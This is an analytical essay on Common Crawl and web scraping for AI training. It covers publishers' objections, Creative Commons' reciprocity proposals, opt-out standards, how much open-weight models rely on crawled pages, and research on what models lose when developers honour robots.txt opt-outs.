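Such a ban would also be hard to enforce. Anyone can download the archive in bulk, and Common Crawl cannot see what they do with it. Someone who receives a filtered dataset from a third party may never have seen Common Crawl's terms. Developers that publish their training data, as AI2 does for Olmo, would be the easiest to catch breaking the ban, while a company that keeps its sources secret could ignore it with little risk.

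Stefan Baack, who wrote the Mozilla Foundation's 2024 study of Common Crawl, made a milder proposal that Common Crawl require users to credit the archive, which would help publishers trace their articles into training datasets. Skrenta told The Atlantic that he didn't plan to do so because policing users was not Common Crawl's job.

Publishers have good reason to doubt that description. Common Crawl's developers have co-written papers on preparing training data and shown AI developers how to use the archive, and Common Crawl hosts derived training datasets, including one for Nvidia, according to PPC Land. In 2012 its founder, Gil Elbaz, said Common Crawl had to make sure people used the data in the right way. It may not be able to police every download, but it could delete pages it has agreed to remove, label the registry more clearly and ask for credit. The Mozilla Foundation would also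 have AI developers fund intermediaries to filter the archive openly and keep the filters up to date.

By early December 2026 neither trade association appeared to have sued Common Crawl. The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have instead accused Brave Software, which makes a web browser and runs a search engine, of selling scraped news to leading AI companies as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*. A ruling against Brave for selling copies would not automatically apply to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives them away. But Digital Content Next similarly accuses Common Crawl of knowingly supplying AI companies with copies they will use to build competing products.

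## The case that scraping and blocking both reduce shared knowledge

Some groups accept much of what both sides say but worry most about how each side reacts to the other. They include Creative Commons, the nonprofit whose free licences let authors permit reuse of their work in advance; Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group that works on internet policy; and Open Future, a European think tank. In their view, AI companies take from the web without giving enough back, and websites respond by shutting crawlers out. Creative Commons warns that "if everyone blocks access, everyone loses." The groups argue that people end up with less reason to share what they know and more trouble reaching what is already on the web.

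### Two kinds of enclosure

*Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes two threats to the knowledge commons as "enclosure", a word that once meant fencing off common land. Lisa Macpherson is at Public Knowledge and Anna Tumadóttir is at Creative Commons.

Extractive enclosure is their term for dominant technology companies treating shared knowledge as free raw material and then locking up data. These companies sign exclusive licences, sue rival AI firms over data and lobby against laws that would make them disclose their training sources. Some also try to keep users inside their own products instead of sending them to the sources. Defensive enclosure means the restrictions and demands, including tighter licences, lawsuits and blocking, that rights holders impose to protect themselves from what they see as exploitation.

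The rose guide is still on the gardener's site after a crawler copies it, so copying alone doesn't enclose it. Enclosure happens when a company keeps what it has gathered for itself. Common Crawl takes pages without paying but gives the copies away, so it fits the definition poorly. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, because it objects to OpenAI is blocking a crawler that encloses very little.

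### How taking leads to blocking

Macpherson and Tumadóttir trace the problem to the breakdown of the old exchange of content for visitors. Authors who share their work for free have little legal power to ask for anything else in return. Creative Commons licences work through copyright, so a condition such as crediting the author has no force where the law lets developers train without permission. In *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026), for example, Tumadóttir recalls the 2019 news that IBM had a facial recognition dataset built largely from Flickr photos with Creative Commons licences. The photographers had agreed to reuse, but probably few expected their photos to be used this way.

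An author who dislikes such uses can put up with them or restrict access for everyone. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) gives examples of three ways to restrict access and the people each one hurts.

| Defence | Example | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | ACM, a computing society, recommends a licence that forbids commercial use and altered versions | People who want to build on the work |
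| Technical | News publishers block bots | Web archives |
| Financial | X charges for access to its data | Researchers |

Restrictive licences may not stop AI developers from training on a paper. A licence that bans altered versions prevents a teacher from publishing a translation, but a developer that trains on the paper under fair use doesn't need the licence. In *Keeping the Internet Human*, a Creative Commons presentation, Hollich (2026) therefore advises authors to choose the most permissive licence that meets their goals.

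Robots.txt has a similar weakness because it stops only the crawlers that obey it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a finding by TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots, that 30 percent of scrapes violate robots.txt rules. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys them, so a publisher that bans every bot may block Common Crawl and still be scraped by some of the bots it wanted to stop. Blocking at the server stops more scrapers but has the side effects on research and archiving that EFF describes.

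Small developers lose too, for much the same reason EFF gives against licensing rules. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group that audited these restrictions, told Mozilla that if the restrictions keep spreading and developers respect them, only established companies will be able to afford the data for the best models. Newcomers would have to choose between respecting site owners' wishes and competing on equal terms.

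Research may suffer less in Europe. Open Future's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) points to an EU copyright exception for research that neither contracts nor technical barriers can override. But a server can still refuse requests from researchers who have a legal right to copy its pages, and Open Future expects blanket restrictions to affect search and web archiving in Europe as well.

Companies that already hold licences or older copies of the web gain an advantage over those that arrive later. If their chatbots become the easiest way to reach information that rivals can't collect, fewer people visit the original sites, and more site owners have a reason to block scrapers.

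The first part of this argument has better support than the rest. Restrictions rose sharply from autumn 2023, but Open Future notes that OpenAI, Google and others began explaining how to block their crawlers at about the same time. Some site owners may have objected earlier and only then learned how to block crawlers. Robots.txt restrictions also apply only to machines, and people can still read the pages, so the number of restricted sites is a poor measure of how much knowledge people have lost. In May 2026 Creative Commons itself saw only "early indications" of a "potentially shrinking commons". By October, Macpherson and Tumadóttir were writing that the commons was "contracting at an alarming rate". To show that this is true for readers as well as crawlers, they would need evidence of more paywalls or less publishing.

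### What developers would give back

Creative Commons proposed its main remedy, CC signals, in June 2025. The organisation in charge of a large collection would attach a signal to it, stating what AI developers should do in return for using the collection. The organisation would always ask for credit, and could also ask developers to do one of three things: support the collection with money or help in kind, support the wider commons in the same way, or make their AI system open.

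Olmo would probably meet the request for openness, since AI2 publishes its data and code. Many open-weight models would not, because the definitions of openness that Creative Commons cited require more than weights. Developers would work out in good faith how much support they owed, based on their use of the collection and their means. Creative Commons warned organisations not to treat the signals as a business model or even as a reliable way to recover costs.

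Nothing forced developers to comply with the signals. Creative Commons hoped companies would follow them as most crawlers had long followed robots.txt, partly because the companies need people to keep publishing. *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports consistent feedback from the community that signals without enforcement don't change who has power. Creative Commons considered adding AI conditions to its licences but held back, because the licences deliberately impose no restrictions beyond copyright and people rely on their terms staying standard.

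Creative Commons is writing a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections through downloads or a software interface, according to *Advancing CC Signals* (Harris, 2026). A contract can bind a developer that accepts it even where copyright wouldn't. The plan in May was to put more conditions on heavy users and exempt public-interest uses entirely.

The contract doesn't bind a company that scrapes the same pages one at a time, or anyone who gets a copy from the company that downloaded them. Developers would therefore have a reason to sign only if the bulk download were cheaper or better than scraping. That may be true of a large, well-organised archive, but the gardener has one small site and nothing to offer in bulk.

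Progress has been slow. Creative Commons planned to release an early test version in November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and now expects to do so in early 2027. Representatives of the Wikimedia Foundation, MIT Open Learning, the Munch Museum and other organisations met in Chicago in November 2026 to work on the contract, and several of the organisations are exploring early adoption. Harris names no AI developer among the participants, although the plan depends on AI developers agreeing to give something back.

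Creative Commons has also tried to put its ideas into other people's systems. Its *CC Signals* (2025) describes a pilot on Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, and work on RSL, a standard for machine-readable licence terms. The RSL work would let developers contribute to a whole community as well as pay individual owners.

Some AI products can credit their sources more easily than others. Creative Commons wants credit to be required when a chatbot fetches a page to answer a question, but Harris accepts that answers drawn from training generally can't be traced to a source.

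### Different rules for different uses

Open Future and the Data Provenance Initiative want site owners to be able to specify which uses they object to. The owner of a recipe site could then refuse AI training without blocking a search engine or an archive.

The IETF's AI Preferences group is drafting a vocabulary for stating how AI systems may use web pages. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the September 2026 draft, defines three categories. "AI training" means using a page to change the weights of a generative model. "AI use" means giving a page to such a model as input when the user didn't supply it directly. "Search" means directing people to the original page with a link, and doesn't include written summaries. A newspaper could therefore accept search but refuse AI use, the category that covers the chatbot answers most likely to replace a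 visit. The working group has not reached consensus on these definitions.

The AIPREF vocabulary classifies uses of web pages regardless of who the user is, so a university that trains a generative model falls into the same category as Google. Creative Commons proposed a partial remedy in April. *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (Zehta, 2026) lists uses that would remain open whatever a site's owner preferred. Anyone could use pages to detect malicious content, and people could use them for translation and accessibility tools. Archives could keep pages if they preserved the owners' preferences, and heritage institutions and nonprofit research or educational organisations could analyse them.

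Common Crawl might qualify as an archive under those terms. It is less clear whether "analysis and research" would let a nonprofit such as AI2 train a model and release it to the public. A strict reading would exclude some of the developers that supporters of this view most want to protect. The September draft of the vocabulary has no section on public-interest uses.

The largest companies have moved faster on a narrower measure, a shared training opt-out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed in late October 2026. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) attributes the proposal to Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Under Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a robots.txt rule names a purpose instead of a crawler. The gardener could refuse training once instead of listing GPTBot, ClaudeBot and every new crawler.

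OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the company's support for the signal is voluntary and that it will implement the signal in the coming months. Google's version will also cover the pages that Gemini retrieves to support its answers, according to Rijo. Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will need another way to opt out.

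The shared opt-out should reduce defensive enclosure if site owners use it instead of blocking crawlers altogether. But the companies have agreed only to let sites refuse training, not to credit, pay or support anyone when sites allow it.

### Who pays for reciprocity

Publishers can fairly ask where the money would come from. Werdmuller (2026), in *To protect the web, we need to renegotiate its value*, recommends Macpherson and Tumadóttir's article but thinks blocking is "completely rational" for newsrooms, which need a direct relationship with their readers to survive. Without a concrete alternative, he expects publishers to keep blocking and AI companies to keep taking. Attribution would not pay a local paper's reporter, and the paper could not rely on a signal to pay its hosting bill, because Creative Commons does not expect the signal to cover costs reliably.

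Macpherson and Tumadóttir's legal position makes this harder. Werdmuller reports that they regard training as fair use, want to protect scraping in the public interest and oppose laws that restrict bots without regard for the public. Those positions protect researchers but leave publishers with fewer ways to make a rich company pay. Publishers' main remaining bargaining power is refusing access, which Macpherson and Tumadóttir want to make unnecessary. Creative Commons' *How to Keep the Internet Human* (2026) acknowledges the problem, calling access control the most uncomfortable tactic because of the collateral damage, but increasingly necessary if AI companies won't act voluntarily.

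Public money could reduce that dependence. The essay quotes Paul Keller of Open Future, who thinks producers of information must act together and governments must redistribute money through "fiscal interventions". A tax on AI companies, for example, could support news and archives without giving anyone a right to refuse training. Those designing the tax would have to decide who qualified for the money, and a small gardening site might find it harder than a newspaper group to prove that it did.

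### Signals that could become vetoes

Defenders of open crawling have the opposite worry, that voluntary preferences could become legal vetoes, as EFF's *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) argues. Keller and Thomson intend their vocabulary for use both where preferences create legal duties and where they don't. They also state that preferences do not affect copyright exceptions, which should protect fair use in the United States. In the EU, however, opt-outs already limit commercial text mining, so a clearer signal would make refusals easier to enforce.

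Open-weight developers could face a further burden. The IETF draft would require anyone who distributes a trained model to pass on information about the preferences attached to its training data, though the group may still drop this requirement. A university that lets people download its model would have to comply, while a company that keeps its weights private and sells access through a chatbot might not.

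In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), a commentary on the article of the same name, the Canadian online-learning writer Stephen Downes argues that there never was a bargain. Most people online are just talking to each other, he writes, and would turn to enclosure only if it had always been part of their business model. He expects a new bargain to favour institutions over people who just want to share their work. In a separate comment on Creative Commons' May plan, he describes the plan as locking down content.

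Downes is probably right about many personal sites. Someone who writes about roses for pleasure may not care where the advice ends up. But organisations without a business model to protect may still need to restrict access. Harris reports that automated bulk access, mostly by commercial AI developers, puts unsustainable demands on the organisations that run large open collections.

His fear about institutions has some basis in the IETF draft. When two parties state conflicting preferences about a page and nothing else settles the matter, the stricter preference applies. If the gardener allowed training and the company hosting the site refused it, a developer following the draft would leave the rose guide out of its training data.

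## How far open-weight models depend on crawled pages

Supporters and critics of scraping both tend to assume that open models need the crawled web, and the few developers who publish their training mixes report numbers that mostly support this. However, Common Crawl's share varies a lot between models, and many open-weight developers publish too little for anyone to calculate it.

### What published training mixes contain

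Olmo 3 is the easiest model to check because Ettinger and colleagues list every source in its pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. Common Crawl pages make up 76.1 percent, and FineMath, a collection of mathematical pages from the same archive, adds 2.6 percent, for a total of almost 79 percent. AI2's crawler, AI2Bot, gathered the scientific PDFs that supply another 13.6 percent. Most of the rest is code from GitHub. *SwaFlow* (2026) recounted the mix with a different tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and found 6.35 trillion tokens, about 75 percent of them from the main Common Crawl portion.

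AI2 could not easily have trained Olmo 3 without Common Crawl. Without that text, the team's cleaned pool of 9.3 trillion tokens would shrink to about 1.1 trillion, 86 percent of them from scientific PDFs. AI2 would have had to repeat this smaller pool about five times to train the model for as long as it did. The team tried not to repeat any kind of text more than roughly four to seven times, so it would have been near its limit, and the model would have been trained on very little ordinary writing.

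AI2 still used less of the archive than it could have. Common Crawl pages made up 87 percent of the pool but only 76 percent of the mix. The team chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and comparing their scores. As a result, the mix contained about three times as many code tokens as the pool.

Soofi S, a German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium, was trained on a more varied mix of sources. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists a pool of about 23 trillion tokens for the first and longest phase of its training. Half of the pool comes from Nemotron-CC, English web text that the chipmaker NVIDIA filtered from Common Crawl. The pool also includes 1.3 trillion tokens of code and 1.1 trillion tokens of mathematics that NVIDIA recovered from web pages in Common Crawl.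 Together these sources make up about 60 percent of the pool.

The true share is probably higher, since some of the German text comes from HPLT, which draws on both Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The figures are also approximate, because they count repeated text each time it appears and come from dataset descriptions that don't all count tokens in the same way.

The consortium also licensed the archives of 916 German newspapers and trade publications. Their 193 million articles make up only 1.3 percent of the first-phase pool, and the archives are the only source that others cannot rebuild from public data. Licensed news may be valuable for its quality, but matching the volume of the web would take a great many such deals.

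*Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of open Arabic-centred models, describes an even smaller role for general web text. It groups the training data by kind of text, so its categories don't show how much of the Arabic or mathematics also came from crawls.

| Model or dataset | Tokens | Share from Common Crawl | Main other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 79% | Scientific PDFs 13.6%, GitHub code 6.9% |
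| Soofi S, first phase | 23 trillion in the pool | At least 60%, including rewritten pages | Code from repositories 9%, German text 7% |
| Jais 2 | Proportions only | Unclear; 40% is English web text | Arabic 28%, mathematics 20%, code 10% |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | All, including rewritten pages | None |

Other fully open projects also rely on the web. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes Marin's training mix as web-dominant and SmolLM3's as heavily filtered web text with 15 percent code and mathematics. Many developers start from corpora that others have already cleaned, such as FineWeb and its multilingual successor, FineWeb2, which both consist of filtered Common Crawl pages. The Swiss open model Apertus was also trained on web data, and its developers removed sites that had opted out.

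### What open-weight developers leave out

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists 23 model families, 21 of which offer open weights, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Open data is much rarer. Droste and colleagues complain that most releases document their training with little more than a total token count. When NVIDIA announced Nemotron-CC, it similarly noted that Meta had trained its Llama models on 15 trillion tokens, but little was known about what those tokens were.

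The lack of detail about training data matters most for the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open-weight models. DeepSeek said in 2024 that it had trained a mathematics model on 120 billion tokens from Common Crawl, but that was one specialised model, and it doesn't establish what share of a current general model's training data comes from Common Crawl.

Common Crawl is a poor source of Chinese text unless developers clean it thoroughly. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled Chinese pages from six Common Crawl releases and sorted the most frequent tokens into categories. Tokens associated with pornography, gambling, gaming, video sites or meaningless phrases made up 79.5 percent of the text they measured in the 2026 release and 34.8 percent in 2024, so the share varies widely between releases. It was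 below 1 percent in five Chinese corpora whose makers had carefully chosen or filtered their sources.

The study counts words, not pages, and some gaming or video terms would appear on good pages. Even so, Chinese developers have a strong reason to get Chinese text from their own crawls or curated collections, though they could still take much of their English text from Common Crawl.

NVIDIA, which also makes open models, discloses more about its training data than most developers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) sorts the model's 20 trillion training tokens into 19 categories, the largest of which supplies about 49 percent of the first phase and 38 percent of the second. On the model's web page, NVIDIA (2026) describes the data as crawled and synthetic and says it has released major portions. But *Stage 0*, NVIDIA's guide to repeating the training with open data, lists several categories with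 no open data, including academic text and one called "crawl++".

### Common Crawl's estimate of 70 to 90 percent

In a December 2024 submission to the British government, Common Crawl claimed to supply 70 to 90 percent of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. The submission also asked for legal protection for its crawling, so Common Crawl had an interest in a high estimate. The submission gives no method, names no models, and doesn't make clear whether the estimate refers to the text that developers collected or the text that models trained on.

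Crawled pages can make up quite different shares of the data collected for a model and the data used to train it. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens that OpenAI assembled for GPT-3 in 2020, but 60 percent of the training mix, because OpenAI drew more heavily on smaller sources that it considered better.

The estimate fits AI2's models well. Common Crawl supplied about 84 percent of the first Olmo corpus and 79 percent of Olmo 3's mix. Soofi S falls below the estimated range if only easily traced sources are counted, though its HPLT text might make up some of the difference. Even if all of Jais 2's English web text and Arabic data came from Common Crawl, the share would be only 68 percent, so the model could be within the range only if much of its mathematics data came from there too.

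Another uncertainty is how to count text that a model has rewritten. The 60 percent figure for Soofi S includes paraphrases, questions and answers, and translations that NVIDIA generated from Common Crawl pages, and it would be lower without them.

The published mixes support the narrower claim that Common Crawl is the largest single source for several fully open models, often by a wide margin. They don't support the estimate of "nearly all", because it covers many models whose developers have never published a breakdown. The estimate may also have been more accurate in 2024 than it is now, as developers have added more code, mathematics and synthetic text.

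### Who captures the benefit

OpenAI can train on Common Crawl's archive without leaving any less for a university. But the two don't get the same value from it, because the raw pages need more work after they're downloaded.

The way crawled pages are cleaned affects how well models trained on them perform. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University cleaned 18 million Common Crawl pages in several ways and trained small models on each version. The raw pages held 17.7 billion tokens, and different methods kept between 5 and 14 billion of them. The team then tested the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.225 when trained on the raw text, 0.214 with the filtering rules behind Google's C4 dataset, and 0.273 with ReScraper, the team's own cleaning model.

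A team that cleans the archive badly can do worse than one that barely cleans it. These are very small models, and the advantage of good cleaning might shrink or grow at larger sizes. But companies with more staff and computing power can test many more cleaning methods, which should let them get more out of the same free pages. Open tools reduce that advantage, and Yu and colleagues have released theirs.

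Large companies can also help small developers directly. The consortium that built Soofi S took most of its pretraining text from NVIDIA's cleaned datasets and trained the model on up to 512 NVIDIA chips. Soofi S beat Olmo 3 and Apertus on the consortium's combined benchmarks in both English and German. The consortium got a strong model without cleaning billions of pages itself, and NVIDIA gained another organisation that needs its chips. But some open developers now depend on a company continuing to publish its data, as well as on Common Crawl.

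Frontier companies also benefit from Common Crawl's archive, even though they run their own crawlers. A crawler that starts today can't collect a page that went offline in 2015 or moved behind a login last year, but the archive may have a copy.

### If Common Crawl closed

If Common Crawl stopped crawling tomorrow, open developers would be little affected at first, because they could still use their existing copies and datasets such as Nemotron-CC and FineWeb. Olmo 3 already trains on web pages Common Crawl collected no later than December 2024. Small models also need less text than they used to. AI2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, reports that its 2.7-billion-parameter model roughly matches the slightly larger SmolLM3 after training on 5.3 trillion tokens instead of 11.2 trillion.

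The loss would grow as the saved pages aged. Models would have no new web text about recent events, software or medicine, and people working on less common languages would have only what others had already collected. The severity would depend on the developer.

Companies that run their own large crawlers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, would lose only a convenient extra source and future copies of pages their crawlers had missed.

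AI2 would be somewhere in the middle. Its crawler found 238 million different PDFs by starting from academic sites and paper repositories, so it can run a focused crawl. Replacing its general web data would be a much bigger job. Olmo 3's cleaned web pool contains 9.7 billion pages, more than four times as many as Common Crawl collected in its latest release. AI2 would have to fetch many more pages than that, because it would also collect useless ones while looking for good ones.

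Consortia such as OpenEuroLLM, which have no budget for crawling, would have the hardest time. They could run a new crawl together, but somebody would have to pay for it, and the result would look a lot like Common Crawl.

A new crawler could avoid some of Common Crawl's waste by first sampling a few pages from each site, an approach that Ostendorff simulated. He estimates that Common Crawl left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched in one early 2024 crawl, although it already had their addresses. At his assumed 1,000 tokens a page, that is 58 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of Olmo 3's training mix. Similar shortfalls over more than 100 crawls would add up to around 6 trillion tokens, but many of the pages would be duplicates.

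The missed pages come disproportionately from national and regional news publishers and from scholarly repositories. Some news publishers are already trying to keep crawlers out, so a crawler that sought the best text might be blocked from much of it. The method also uses classifiers that may underrate some languages and kinds of writing, so a crawler that relied on them too heavily could miss the text that a small-language project needs.

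Ostendorff's simulations used only pages that Common Crawl had already collected. A real crawler would also have to discover new addresses, wait between requests and revisit pages that had changed. His work makes a cheaper independent crawl look possible, especially for a narrow purpose, but it doesn't show that a small developer could afford to replace Common Crawl.

### Synthetic text and distillation

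Developers can also use a model to generate more text from what they have. Nearly a third of Nemotron-CC, 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens, is synthetic. Much of the synthetic text that Soofi S uses from the Nemotron-CC datasets consists of web pages rephrased or turned into questions and answers. The datasets also include English translations of pages in other languages.

The rose guide could therefore enter a corpus as the original page, a paraphrase and a list of questions about pruning, all from one visit by CCBot. This reduces the need for new crawling, which should help the gardener's server, but the paraphrase and the questions still depend on the guide.

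Rewriting text can greatly improve particular skills. NVIDIA generated factual questions from Wikipedia articles and added them to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40 to 50 percent. A set of legal datasets, many of them built from court decisions, regulations and contracts, raised average accuracy on a group of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7 percent.

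NVIDIA added the synthetic text to models already trained on trillions of tokens. Neither test compared training on synthetic text from the start with training on ordinary web pages. The gains suggest that synthetic text is a good supplement, particularly when it puts facts into a form that a model can learn from easily, but they are weak evidence that it could replace a broad collection of human writing.

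Good German text is scarce, so the consortium behind Soofi S repeated its best German web pages more than eight times in the training data and added machine translations of English pages. Some of the model's German therefore comes from English text in Common Crawl.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, such as its solutions to problems, explanations of its reasoning or judgments about text. NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen models to write many of its factual and legal questions, and ReScraper was trained partly on a Qwen model's decisions about which pages to keep.

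In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Reuters quotes a US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

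If the US official is right, Chinese open-weight models get some of their strength from American companies' models, and less from Common Crawl than its supporters suggest. But those American models also learned from scraped pages, so a model distilled from them still depends on websites, and the path from a page to the model is even harder to trace.

A distilled model also learns little about events missing from its teacher's training data, so somebody still has to collect new text. If the teacher is a private model, its owner can raise the price, forbid its use for training competitors or cut off access. Common Crawl can't easily do that to people who already have its files. Developers can avoid the problem by using open-weight teachers such as Qwen, but only while companies like Alibaba keep releasing them.

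## What models lose when developers honour opt-outs

Fully open models get most of their text from crawled pages, so removing every page whose owner objects ought to make them worse. If the loss in quality is small, owners can refuse training without doing open developers much harm, and developers have little excuse for ignoring opt-outs. A large loss would favour companies that can pay for access or that collect the pages anyway.

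### Measuring the data compliance gap

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) call this loss the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained only on data from sites that have not opted out. The two models must otherwise match, including in size and amount of training. The loss varies with the subject of the test and the scale of training, so no single figure holds for all models.

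The researchers, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, started with FineWeb-Edu, a set of English Common Crawl pages that a classifier rated as educational. CCBot obeyed robots.txt when it collected these pages, but many site owners wrote their rules later. So the team checked each site's robots.txt file from January 2025 and removed the pages that it blocked for a list of AI crawlers, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot. If the gardener allowed CCBot in 2019 but blocked it in 2024, the team would remove the rose guide.

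This removed 8 percent of the tokens. News, technology and health sites lost the most documents. The overall mix of topics hardly changed, with slightly less news and science and slightly more text from personal blogs.

The team then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of the corpus, using 100 billion tokens for each, and ran both models on ten standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language. The model trained on the unfiltered corpus had a mean score of 42.5, and the model trained on the filtered corpus had 42.8. To simulate a web on which every news publisher opts out, the team also removed 1,158 news sites from the filtered corpus, which cut another 4 percent of the tokens. A third model, trained on the remaining text, scored 42.6.

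| Test | Score from guessing | All data | Opt-outs removed | Opt-outs and news removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| ARC-Easy | About 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Mean of all ten tests | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
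| Mean without Winogrande | | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models lose almost no general knowledge when developers honour opt-outs, and that newspaper articles may matter less than people expect. The scores are weaker evidence for this than the averages suggest, because the models were guessing on some of the tests. CommonsenseQA offers five possible answers, so random guessing would score about 20 percent. All three models scored between 20 and 21 percent, so we can't tell from this test which one learned more. OpenBookQA has much the same problem.

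The filtered model's small advantage comes entirely from Winogrande, which asks which of two things a pronoun refers to. Removing news and health pages seems unlikely to help a model with pronouns, so the gain is probably due to chance. Without Winogrande, the filtered model scores slightly lower, at 41.1 against 41.4. Chance seems to have a similar effect on a test of difficult school science questions, where scores fell from 34.1 to 32.8 when the team removed opted-out sites, then rose to 35.1 when it removed the news as well. With one model per corpus, a difference of a point or two means little. Any loss of general knowledge was too small to detect with these models and tests.

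The design also did not measure the effect of training on less text. Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, a small part of what was available, since the filtered corpus that the team used for its later experiments had 4.5 trillion. Removing 8 percent of the pool therefore changed which pages a model was trained on but not the amount of text. A developer that trains on nearly all the good text it can find would also have less to train on.

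### Medicine, tables and false claims

The ten tests mostly cover general knowledge, so Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The filtered model did noticeably worse on two types, structural knowledge (facts that appear in tables, lists or databases) and adversarial knowledge (statements altered to mislead a model). The paper shows both gaps in a chart but doesn't give the scores in its text. The researchers suggest that tables are common on the science and medical sites that block crawlers, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. Both explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test them by putting only those pages back.

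The researchers did run that kind of test for three subjects. They took a model trained only on filtered text and finished its training in several ways. One version continued with filtered text alone, while each of the others also trained on the blocked pages on news, on medicine, or on mathematics and science. The medical pages came from sites such as WebMD, Healthline and JAMA Network.

After training on 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the version with medical pages scored 63.0 on PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical research, against 61.4 for the version without them. On Pinocchio's health and science questions, it scored 46.9 against 44.5. Restoring the other subjects made little difference to scores. With news pages, the score on questions drawn from Reuters articles fell from 65.1 to 64.6, and with mathematics and science pages, the score on a school science test stayed at 90.0. The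 science test measures factual knowledge, so it would miss a loss in mathematical or scientific reasoning.

The best-supported loss from honouring opt-outs is therefore around two points in medicine. This loss seems to grow with training, since in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens the medical pages raised the health and science score by only 0.6 points and didn't improve PubMedQA. The medical scores don't fit one caption in the paper, which describes the gap as becoming less prominent with longer training.

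Two details make the medical result harder to interpret. The blocked medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, while the blocked news sites in this test supplied about 1 billion, so medicine may stand out partly because more of it was missing. The team also restored the pages in their natural proportion, so medical text made up only about 0.2 percent of the final stage of training. Either a small amount of good medical text helps a lot, or some of the gain is due to chance. Versions of the model that received no medical pages differed from one another by about a point on the same health and science questions.

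### Copies that survive the filter

Removing a website from a training corpus doesn't remove everything it published. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for documents sharing a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens with New York Times pages. These made up 0.354 percent of the unfiltered corpus and 0.267 percent of the filtered one, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Much of it came from other sites that had republished Times articles, and the Times's robots.txt file applies only to its own site.

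These copies probably help explain why removing 1,158 news sites did so little damage. The third model did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where a loss of news should show first. It could still learn about events from reposts, encyclopedias and unlisted sites. The experiment measured what a model loses when developers obey robots.txt. A model that never saw the publishers' reporting in any form might lose more.

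The same result also means that opting out removes less of a publisher's work from a model than the publisher might hope, though it does reduce copying. The team gave its models the openings of Times articles and measured how closely they reproduced the rest. The longest identical passage averaged about 23 tokens for the unfiltered model and 21 for the filtered one. On multiple-choice questions about facts from the articles, the unfiltered model scored 28.9 percent and the filtered one 27.5, where guessing among the four answers would give 25. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, adding the blocked news back made no difference to scores on those questions.

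### Larger models and more refusals

Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether their result holds for larger models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can't lose detailed knowledge that it was too small to hold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which the team tested for comparison, scored 24.4 percent on the questions about Times articles at 0.5 billion parameters and 36.4 percent at 7 billion. Larger models learn more of this kind of detail, so they have more of it to lose when developers honour opt-outs.

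Even a big project can have more text than it needs. Olmo 3's cleaned pool was about one and a half times the size of its training mix, so its developers could lose 8 percent of the pool and still fill the mix without repeating pages more often. But they wanted only the better pages. If the sites that opt out have a disproportionate share of those, the developers would have to accept worse pages or repeat the remaining good ones more often.

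The 8 percent figure is also nearly two years old. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* examined FineWeb-Edu pages collected before 2024 and found that over 20 percent of the tokens came from domains that, by August 2025, blocked Common Crawl from those pages. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the paper's sample included only domains among the million most visited, and popular sites block crawlers more often than others.

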